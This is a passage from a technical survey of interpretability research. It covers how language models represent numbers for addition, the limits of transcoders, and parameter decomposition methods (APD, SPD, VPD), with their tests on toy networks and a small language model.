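Nikankin and colleagues had already found many of the same rules in individual neurons. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four arithmetic operations. In Llama3-8B, attention heads brought the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers from the middle of the network onward produced the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, as measured by the normalised score of the correct answer.

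To test the rules, they removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and by less on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because several rules support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, brought accuracy close to zero. The rules developed gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

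Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that these models represent a number by its size and by its positions on several circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. It has nine coordinates:

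$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{for } T=2,5,10,100\right].$$

A matrix fitted to the model's activations converts these coordinates into a vector in the residual stream. Adding the two numbers' angles on each circle gives the angle for the sum, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it says about the sum |
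|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

As in modular addition, the extra circles help separate similar answers, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They ran GPT-J with a different first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the correct number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Substituting the real activation raised it by 8.34, the activation's nine largest principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. Removing the helix directions did about as much damage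 as removing the number's whole activation, so the model depends on them.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the score of the answer. The model still answered 80% of the problems correctly when only about 1% of the neurons could vary and the rest were held at their averages. Replacing the inputs of that 1% with formulas made of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ kept roughly 75% of the performance.

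The two accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest, because a threshold on a helix coordinate can produce a heuristic. Consider a neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}\!\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}-0.9\right),$$

where $s$ is the sum. For sums that end in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron's activation is 0.1. For sums that end in 4 or 6, the cosine is 0.81 and the activation is 0. This neuron implements the rule "the sum ends in 5", and it does so by reading a circle of period 10. With a period of 100, a centre of 92 and a threshold of 0.95, a similar neuron would respond to sums from 87 to 97. The helix could be the form in which the model stores numbers, while the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them.

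Ameisen and colleagues similarly regard the paths for last digit and rough size as more and less precise versions of the calculation on circles. However, some of their features respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95, a pattern that waves do not describe well. The helix also did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably isn't a complete account of how these models represent numbers.

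The accounts conflict over how the model combines the numbers. In the first, it rotates the helices by a general rule that covers every pair. In the second, it uses table entries and approximate ranges, with different neurons covering different pairs, so errors should depend on how well the neurons cover each pair. When Llama3-8B answered wrongly, no fewer heuristic neurons applied than when it answered correctly, but they contributed slightly less to the correct answer's score. This fits the second account but doesn't exclude a noisy version of the first. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once, and their evidence for it was weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

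Work from 2026 gives more support to shared representations than to a separate method for every task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, although a circle matching the cycle's length might seem more natural. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes a numerical frame shared across operations and modalities. The neurons seem more specialised, since Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. These findings would fit a common representation of numbers with partly separate neurons for each operation, but they leave open whether the neurons for addition carry out a rotation.

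### The computation between the activations

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not settle that question because they had identified the step's inputs and outputs but not how the model computes one from the other. Layers 14 to 18 receive the helices for $a$ and $b$ and produce the one for $a+b$. The model might multiply sines and cosines as in the standard identity, but the researchers could not isolate those products. The same problem arises with the two small networks for finding a maximum. Both return 5 when given 5 and 3, so only their internal operations distinguish them.

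Interventions narrow down the possibilities, but they act on values too. If changing the helix for 36 changes the answer in the right way, the later layers use the helix, but many different sets of weights could use it that way. A flexible intervention can even supply a connection that the model lacks, as parasite features show. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition (CODEC)*, by Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, analyses how much hidden neurons contribute to the output as well as how active they are. In image classifiers and models of the retina, this revealed causal processes that activations alone could not. This is a more direct way to study what neurons do, but we still need to explain how the weights produce each neuron's contribution.

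A transcoder has weights that map inputs to outputs, but they are not the original model's weights. Even a transcoder that imitates the model perfectly on the training data could compute a different function on other inputs. The cross-layer design can also change the apparent order of the model's steps. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed this into features in the first layer that write to all the later ones. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the model builds up its answer gradually, the graph misrepresents that process.

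Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compared a transcoder's features with neurons that Hanna and colleagues (2023) had found in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it, so the boundary moves with the input. The most influential transcoder feature instead promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Another feature contributed only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 06 and 14. Many such features could together produce the right output, but a graph of them would suggest a different procedure from the one the neurons carry out. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt,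 which may exaggerate the difference.

The transcoder's weights are also hard to interpret across all prompts, because features that are never active together can still have strong connections. This happens because millions of features share the residual stream. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming games had no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues could remove much of this interference by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together, but the description then depends on activation statistics as well as the weights. The weighting also hides connections through which one feature keeps another inactive. For two-digit addition, where they could restrict the analysis to relevant features, most connections made sense.

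In a small enough model, researchers can explain the step directly from the original weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a relatively simple structure in the matrices that implement an induction head. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and they found in experiments that only three of those dimensions accounted for the head's emergence. Large models are much harder to analyse this way. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour partly because MLP layers make the weights much more complicated to interpret.

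## Splitting the weights into parts: the method and its tests on known answers

To explain a step in terms of the original weights, researchers must first decide which weights belong to it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed leaving this choice to an optimisation procedure in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The procedure treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and searches for vectors that add up to it, each of which should contain one mechanism. This general approach is called parameter decomposition.

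The first network for finding the larger of two numbers, which computes $b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$, is small enough to split by hand. Its parameter vector, (1, −1, 1, 1), lists the neuron's two input weights, the weight of the direct connection from $b$, and the neuron's output weight. The first part, (0, 0, 1, 0), copies $b$ to the output. The second part, (1, −1, 0, 1), adds the amount, if any, by which $a$ exceeds $b$. When $a=3$ and $b=5$, the neuron's activation is 0, so deleting the second part leaves the output at 5. When $a=5$ and $b=3$, deleting it changes the output from 5 to 3.

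### Why look for mechanisms among the parameters

Networks learn their mechanisms through gradient descent on their weights, so Braun and colleagues think it natural to look for those mechanisms as vectors in parameter space. The full parameter vector implements everything the network does and the zero vector implements nothing, so a vector that implements part of the network's computation should lie somewhere in between. Such a vector can combine weights from any number of neurons, heads and layers. Suppose a network has learned that the sky is blue and stores this fact in a few neurons scattered over several layers. A single vector can hold exactly the weights involved. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs that require the fact, and deleting the vector should leave the output on all other inputs unchanged.

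The pieces are meant to be steps in the network's algorithm, whereas features are properties of the input. Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property that activates a particular mechanism. Without a restriction like this, any function of the input could count as a feature, including "contains a cat or a car". Under their definition, this would count only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination.

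Bushnaq and colleagues state that the method assumes each input uses only some of a typical network's mechanisms, or uses some more than others. If every part mattered on every input, the method could not separate them. A successful decomposition would therefore be evidence that a network is modular, but a failed one could mean either that the network is not modular or that the search went wrong.

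### Four requirements

Countless sets of vectors add up to the same weights. Bushnaq and colleagues narrow them down with four requirements, each of which excludes a different kind of bad decomposition:

| Requirement | What it demands | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The pieces add up to the original weights | Pieces of a different network that gives the same outputs |
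| Minimality | As few pieces as possible matter on any one input | A separate piece for every single weight |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Removing the unneeded pieces in any combination leaves the output unchanged | A made-up piece for every training example |
| Simplicity | Each piece contains as little machinery as possible | The whole network as one piece |

Braun and colleagues started by requiring parameter faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. The next version of the method added the requirement about combinations. These requirements can conflict, so the procedure minimises a weighted sum of penalties, and the researchers choose the weights.

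### Masks and losses

Current versions split each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and a penalty on its squared entries keeps it small. Researchers can then group subcomponents that work together, including ones from different matrices, into larger components.

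Each subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each input, or for each token in a language model. To test whether these values are right, the procedure multiplies every subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ and runs the network with the altered matrix $W'$:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top} + m_\Delta \Delta.$$

The number $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so the mask lies between $g_c$ and 1. Suppose a subcomponent normally adds 5 along its write direction and has an importance of 0.2. If $r_c = 0.5$, the mask is $0.2 + 0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.6$ and the subcomponent adds 3. As $r_c$ varies from 0 to 1, the contribution ranges from 1 to 5, and the network's output should stay the same throughout. With an importance of 1 the contribution would always be 5, and with an importance of 0 it could be anything from 0 to 5. The remainder always has an importance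 of 0, because the network's output should never depend on it.

Two losses then pull in opposite directions:

$$L_{\text{recon}} = D\big(f(x\,|\,W),\, f(x\,|\,W')\big), \qquad L_{\text{imp}} = \sum_c g_c^{\,p}.$$

The reconstruction loss measures the difference $D$ between the original and altered networks' outputs. By itself, it would favour an importance of 1 for everything, which would prevent any change. The importance penalty pushes every value towards 0. During training, its exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4, so the penalty on an importance of 0.2 rises from 0.04 to about 0.53, while the penalty on an importance of 1 stays at 1. By the end, the penalty on small importances is large relative to their size, which tends to push them all the way to 0.

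Measuring the importances directly would require trying far too many removals, so a separate neural network learns to predict them. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a 67-million-parameter language model, their predictor was a transformer that received the activations from every layer. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model. A predictor this large could perform some of the model's computation, much as the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues studied did. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training with the predicted importances as the masks trivially gave almost perfect outputs, but they warn that this would not show that the pieces capture the model's computation. Varying the masks between $g_c$ and 1 makes it harder for the predictor to perform that computation instead, because an unneeded piece may still be present.

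### Why the test has to cover every combination

Suppose two pieces write along the same direction on some input, one adding 3 and the other −3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would let both have an importance of 0. But removing only one shifts the total by 3. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the total is $3m_A - 3m_B$, which stays at 0 only if the masks are equal. A stricter test that varies the masks separately therefore requires both pieces to count as important, because if only one had an importance of 1, the other could still be removed.

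Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a useless decomposition that would pass the weaker test. It has one piece for each training example, which produces the network's output on that example by itself. The piece's importance is 1 on that example and 0 on every other. One more piece, which is never important, makes the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition needs only one piece per input and reproduces every output exactly, but it is just a lookup table of the training data, which someone could make up without looking inside the network.

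A network that doubles its input with a single weight of 2 shows how the stricter test catches this. Suppose the training examples are 1 and 3. The false decomposition gives each example its own piece with a weight of 2, then adds a piece with a weight of −2 to bring the total back to 2. On the input 1, the piece for that example gives the right answer, 2. If the piece for 3 stays in as well, the weight becomes 4 and the network wrongly outputs 4. A genuine decomposition has one piece with a weight of 2, which serves both examples.

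This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on $x_1$ and another set explains it on $x_2$, a network with both sets should still give approximately the right output on both. Researchers could then build up from explaining single inputs to explaining a kind of behaviour, such as closing brackets, and perhaps eventually the whole model.

### The frequency penalty

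Limiting pieces to rank one does not fully guarantee that they are simple. If two unrelated circuits read along $v_1$ and $v_2$ but write along the same direction $u$, their sum is still a rank-one matrix:

$$u v_1^{\top} + u v_2^{\top} = u\,(v_1+v_2)^{\top}.$$

In one theoretical construction, 64 circuits fit into layers of 21 neurons and share neurons in groups of eight, so the method could merge each group into one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in practice, where some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed with or against the read direction.

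The importance penalty gives no reason to separate merged circuits. Suppose eight circuits are each important on 10 different tokens. As one merged piece, they are important on 80 tokens, and as eight pieces they are important on 10 tokens each. The total is 80 either way. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. If $n_c$ is the number of tokens on which piece $c$ is important, and all importances are 0 or 1, the penalty before averaging over the batch is

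$$\sum_c n_c \log_2(1+n_c).$$

The penalty is $80\log_2 81 \approx 507$ for the merged piece and $8\cdot 10\log_2 11 \approx 277$ for the eight separate pieces together. Splitting a mechanism that really is a single unit does not lower the penalty. If such a mechanism were split in two and the network needed both halves on all 80 tokens, the penalty for each half would be 507, and the total would double to about 1,014.

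Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula mostly by trial and error, with some support from an argument about description length, and are not confident that it is the best choice. The formula deals with one way a rank-one piece can hide complexity, but there may be others.

### Three versions of the method

The method took this form over three versions:

| | APD (January 2025) | SPD (June 2025) | VPD (May 2026) |
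|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Full parameter vectors | Rank-one matrices | Rank-one matrices and a remainder |
| How it decides what an input needs | Takes the pieces with the highest gradient estimates | Predicts each importance from that piece's own activation | Predicts all importances together from every layer |
| How it tests removal | Removes all the other pieces at once | Removes random amounts of each piece | Also searches for the most damaging amounts |
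| How it keeps pieces simple | Penalises high rank | Allows only rank one | Adds the frequency penalty |

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the version that Braun and colleagues introduced, needed too many computing resources for anything but toy models. Each piece was as large as the network, so 100 pieces took up 100 times as much memory as the network itself. Someone also had to choose in advance how many pieces to keep active. The results were very sensitive to this number, and nobody would know it for a real model.

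APD estimated a piece's effect from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change. The gradient can be a poor guide to the effect of removing the whole piece. For example, if an attention head already gives one token almost all of its attention, a tiny change to that token's score makes hardly any difference, so the gradient is close to 0. But removing the piece that produces the score might move the attention to other tokens.

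*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimates with learned importances and tested them directly with random masks. The method, SPD, uses far less memory, because a rank-one piece of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. A piece's random mask is almost never exactly 0, even if its predicted importance is 0, so every piece receives a training signal on almost every input, and training can correct a wrong importance.

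However, random masks rarely produce the worst combination. With pieces that write 3 and −3 and both have an importance of 0, the average shift is 1, but the largest possible shift is 3. The gap can be much wider with thousands of pieces. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, also adjusts the masks by gradient ascent to make the reconstruction loss as large as possible. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importances to keep the loss low even under these masks. It still includes random masks, because without them it tends to stall early on and optimises for the worst case rather than average performance.

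VPD still needs careful tuning. If the importance penalty is too strong, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the outputs badly, and if it is too weak, too many pieces are active at once. The learning rates for the pieces and the adversarial masks also usually need adjusting for each new model. On a language model, runs with different random seeds produced pieces that only partly matched. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later paper, reports that VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. This is not an independent assessment, because the paper proposes a competing method to fix these problems.

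### Recovering features from superposition

The tests with known answers used APD and SPD. The simplest test used the toy network from Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two activations. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and each column holds the direction for one feature. A column matters only when its feature is present, so the right answer is five pieces with one column each. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting matrices, finds at most two pieces because the matrix has rank 2.

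APD found the five columns with almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998), but made them about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspected that the penalty for high rank was shrinking them while the other losses pushed toward correct outputs. The five-feature case was also brittle, working only when they took the gradient estimates from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that did not help elsewhere. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, training was more stable, and the columns were about 6% too short.

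SPD recovered the same columns, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the correct ones. For the five-feature network, it started with 20 pieces, and the 15 it did not need ended up close to zero. This is useful because nobody would know the right number of pieces for a real model.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then made the task harder by putting an identity matrix between the two activations and the output weights. This matrix passes both numbers on unchanged and is needed in full for almost every input, so it should be split into two pieces. A transcoder could keep lowering its loss by describing such a step with more and more features, each for a narrower set of inputs. Parameter decomposition should not be able to do this, because its pieces have to add up to the matrix. SPD found five pieces for the features and two for the identity matrix. APD failed to recover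 the right mechanisms.

### Compressed computation

The next test was supposed to involve computation as well as storage. The network receives 100 inputs, few of which are active at once, and has to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each one. A direct connection carries $x_i$, and a layer of 50 neurons has to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for all 100 inputs. The trained network had a lower error than it would have had by computing 50 of these functions with one neuron each and ignoring the other 50. It seemed to share its neurons among the functions, with several contributing to each. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation.

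APD found a piece for each of the 100 functions, and each piece used mostly the same neurons as the original network did for that function. To check that the pieces were separate, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at random. The output barely changed if they kept the pieces for the active inputs, but the error grew a lot if they removed them. Some pieces also helped compute a second function, so removing them could cause errors where there should have been none. Other pieces stopped being used during training, so the researchers started with 130 to end up with 100.

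For the matrix leading into the neurons, SPD also found 100 pieces, and they matched the network more closely than APD's. For the matrix leading out of the neurons, APD had found about 100 pieces, roughly one per function, whereas SPD found 50 that were nearly always active together, which amounts to one component of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD was right and that APD had too many or too few pieces active at a time.

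They had been unsure which answer to expect, so the test did not really have a known answer for this matrix. The result also depended on the strength of the importance penalty. When the penalty was too weak, several pieces were important for a single input. When it was too strong, SPD also split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function, though the high reconstruction loss was a warning sign. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this false splitting to a technical flaw in SPD that allowed masks to fall slightly below 0.

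Researchers tested whether the method could find mechanisms that cross layers by spreading the same network's neurons over several layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, APD found pieces that used neurons in both, but more of these pieces served two functions than in the single-layer network. SPD found the expected structure there and in a network with 51 neurons over three layers and 102 functions, which was too difficult for APD. However, each SPD piece belongs to a single matrix, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey used their knowledge of the task to group the pieces across layers. The results also varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the pieces made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, and the three researchers could not explain why.

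### Did the toy task contain the right computation?

A more basic objection is that the network may not have been computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026, first posted online in June 2025), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the network's low error to an unintended effect of its architecture.

The network represents its 100 inputs as random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. These directions are nearly at right angles, but not exactly. The direct connection that should return each $x_i$ therefore also returns a little of the other inputs, and the neurons have to correct for this. If $W_E$ is the matrix that holds the directions, what the neurons have to produce is really

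$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^{\top}W_E.$$

So the neurons can lower the error by learning some of the linear term $Mx$, without computing any more ReLU functions.

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to 0, the network did no better than if it had computed 50 functions and ignored the rest. For inputs between −1 and 1, ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6, so ignoring half of them gives an average of 1/12, or about 0.083, across all the functions. A random $M$ restored the advantage, which grew with the size of $M$ up to a point. A network trained with $M$ lost its advantage as soon as training continued without $M$, so $M$ did more than help training find a better solution. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network, but a solution they built from $M$ alone reproduced the general pattern of its errors.

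Braun and colleagues had avoided the term "computation in superposition" because they suspected that their network might be doing something slightly different. The criticism removes much of the reason for calling 100 separate functions the right answer, but it does not show that the decompositions are wrong, since the pieces closely match the network's own weights. The criticism also weakens the multi-layer tests, which use the same task and the same kind of random directions. It does not affect the superposition and identity-matrix tests.

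Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran a better test in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the direct connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Suppose one solution has errors of 0 and 1 on two functions, and another has errors of 0.8 on both. The squares add up to 1 for the first and 1.28 for the second, which favours getting one function right and ignoring the other. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.82, which favours sharing. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts this with toy networks that only have to store features, where the squared error is enough to produce sharing.

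The new network handled all 100 functions about equally well. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. The set of neurons identified the function. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations for one input onto the neurons for another, the largest output was always the one for the second input. Given these sets of neurons, a description with three further numbers had a loss 1.13 times the network's, compared with about 28 times for a network that ignored half the functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on the new network but had not done so by July 2026.

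### An induction head in a toy transformer

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) tested SPD on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLP layers. Each input was a sequence of random tokens in which a special marker appeared once at a random position and again at the end. The network had to output the token that followed the first marker. The expected solution was the two-step induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues had found in similar models.

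Christensen and Smith first had to change how SPD predicted importances, because its predictor processed each token separately. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it might have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the later one probably matters more for predicting "manager". They added a small attention network so that the predictor could also use the other tokens.

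The decomposition had one piece in each query and key matrix, one in the first layer's value matrix and 11 in the second layer's. The pieces were important mostly at the positions where the two-step circuit would need them. On average, about five of the 11 were active at the token the network had to copy. Christensen and Smith think this is because one direction cannot carry enough information to distinguish 128 possible tokens. They worked out that the first layer's key matrix matches each token with the position after it. When they left the position information out of the query, the next token's attention to the first marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

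This is more convincing than finding a part that correlates with induction, because the parts add up almost exactly to the original weights and the network still works when only the important ones remain. But the attention pattern in the first layer did not match the original closely. The KL divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical patterns, was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Training compared only the networks' final outputs. Some of the mismatch may be at positions that don't affect the answer, but matching outputs can't rule out a change in the intermediate step. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that the true mechanism is hard to establish even in a toy transformer, and that most of their evidence for the decomposition comes from ablations.

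They also identified a risk in decomposing a model on very little data. If most of the pieces go unused, training can write a new, smaller circuit into them instead of finding the model's own. To make this harder, they replaced only some of the model's layers at a time, so that the pieces had to work alongside the original weights.

### How much robustness to demand

Taken literally, mechanistic faithfulness requires the output to stay the same under every possible removal of unneeded pieces. This may be too strict for a network with superposition. Suppose 100 idle circuits each add a little noise to the same activation, with 50 adding 0.1 and 50 adding −0.1. The noise cancels, and removing random amounts of each circuit typically shifts the total by only about 0.3. An adversary that removed all the positive contributions and kept all the negative ones would shift it by 5, which might well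 change the output. To prevent this, the method would have to count all 100 circuits as important, even though the network hardly uses them.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-2 small. Their circuit behaved like the model when parts were removed at random, but not when a search chose which parts to remove. The search had found something missing from the circuit. An adversary can therefore succeed because of either a real omission or a lucky alignment of noise, and we can't tell which from the size of the effect.

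Bushnaq and colleagues try to distinguish systematic defects from chance noise by limiting how closely the adversary can fit its masks to one input. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary has to use the same masks for every sequence in a batch. Noise that happens to line up on one input will usually not line up on the others, whereas a systematic defect should cause errors on many of them. During training, the adversary keeps its masks from one batch to the next and updates them only three times at each step. This takes less compute than starting afresh, but the masks could get stuck where they cause little error, so the evaluation starts with new ones.

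The test can also be too strict because it treats subcomponents separately. If the subcomponents that write 3 and −3 belong to a single component, removing just one of them splits that component, which may be little evidence of whether the network needs the whole component. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so it has to allow for removals that grouping would rule out. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes serious problems in practice.

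They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest basing it on the removals people would actually want to make. For example, someone might erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the pieces that matter for that subject. The model should then behave as before on other subjects, and this set of pieces is unlikely to line up with the noise on many unrelated inputs. On this view, the idle circuits do affect the output a little, so a description that omits them is mostly, but not completely, faithful.

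This standard is reasonable for editing, but it means that how robust a decomposition must be depends on its purpose. Someone who wanted to rule out a rare behaviour would have to account for unusual combinations that an editor could ignore. The language model's decomposition withstands a weak adversary but not a strong one, and Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the model.

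## What the decomposition of a language model found

The earlier tests used networks whose mechanisms researchers already knew, or thought they knew. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a language model whose mechanisms nobody knew. They trained it to predict the next token on the Pile, a large public collection of prose, scientific writing and code. The model has four layers, each with six attention heads and 3,072 neurons, and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. About 28 million of its 67 million parameters are in the attention and MLP layers, and the rest turn tokens into vectors and back. The decomposition covers 24 matrices, four from the attention and two from the MLP in each of the four layers.

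The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use after training. Most of these were in the first layer (3,709) and the last (3,472), while the second layer had only 848. The model needed an average of 205 at each token position, or 2.1% of those in use.

A rank-one piece of one of the largest matrices takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to store, so 205 pieces take fewer than 800,000, less than 3% of the 28 million. The full set, at 1,536 to 3,840 numbers per piece, takes between 15 and 38 million, so it saves much less, if anything. The decomposition therefore gives a short description of what the model does at one token, but not of the model as a whole.

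### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

If the importances are right, the model should predict text about as well with only the needed pieces as with all its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with the usual loss for language models, the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token. They also converted each loss into "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss. Every row below except the first leaves out the remainder $\Delta$.

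| What the model runs on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
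| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When the model runs with only the needed pieces, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, and the typical probability it gives the right token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. This seemingly small drop corresponds to a lot of training compute, because loss falls slowly late in training. With only these pieces, the model predicts about as well as it did after roughly a tenth of its training.

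The 82% figure only confirms that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the explanation. In the rows below it, which are more informative, adding random amounts of the supposedly unneeded pieces lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, and adding all of them lowers it to 2.72. These pieces therefore help the model, even if each one matters little at any given token.

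Few other studies report compute recovered. Bushnaq and colleagues found one, which replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of features. Even with 16 million features, the reconstruction recovered only 10% of the compute. VPD recovered a similar share or more while replacing every layer, but of a far smaller model. The comparison also assumes that both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

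The results are much worse when an adversary chooses how much to remove of each piece judged unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and altered models, using the same masks for all 128 sequences in a batch. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation by the adversary, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the strongest adversary made the model confidently wrong.

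Some of this may be noise, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible. They describe the current one as somewhat robust to about 20 steps. Even then, the model's text was not complete nonsense.

### Transcoders and feature splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with the obvious alternative, transcoders, by training both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. These parts are hard to count fairly because a cross-layer feature can write to several layers and VPD needs pieces from two matrices for each MLP layer, so they counted in three ways: active parts per matrix or transcoder, active parts per reconstructed MLP layer, and total active parameters. VPD had the smallest rise in loss on all three.

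However, Bushnaq and colleagues had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained, as is usual, to reproduce the output of each MLP layer. A test based on the final output therefore favours VPD. When they trained the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer did better on every measure. Its remaining advantage was that, unlike the transcoders, it did not overfit to its training objective. The first result is thus weak evidence that weights are easier than activations to split into a few active parts.

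To compare how interpretable the parts were, the researchers showed a language model four text samples on which a part was active and one "intruder" on which it was not, then asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's parts scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way and better than transcoders trained on the final output, but they scored much worse unless importances below 0.1 were ignored. This cutoff seems reasonable, since it raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

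Many pieces have an obvious theme. In the second layer's attention, one value piece responds to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to words about time, such as "December" and "2002". The intruder test checks only whether the inputs that need a piece have something in common, not what the piece does with them. The automatic labels can also be wrong. They missed that two query pieces mostly respond to a token's position near the start of the text.

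VPD had a clearer advantage on feature splitting, the tendency of larger transcoders to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. A small transcoder might have a single feature for opening brackets, while a larger one might have separate features for brackets in code, mathematics and ordinary prose. The larger transcoder would reproduce the activations better, but its separate features may not correspond to anything in the original network. VPD should be less prone to splitting because an adversary can leave duplicate pieces in, as in the doubling example.

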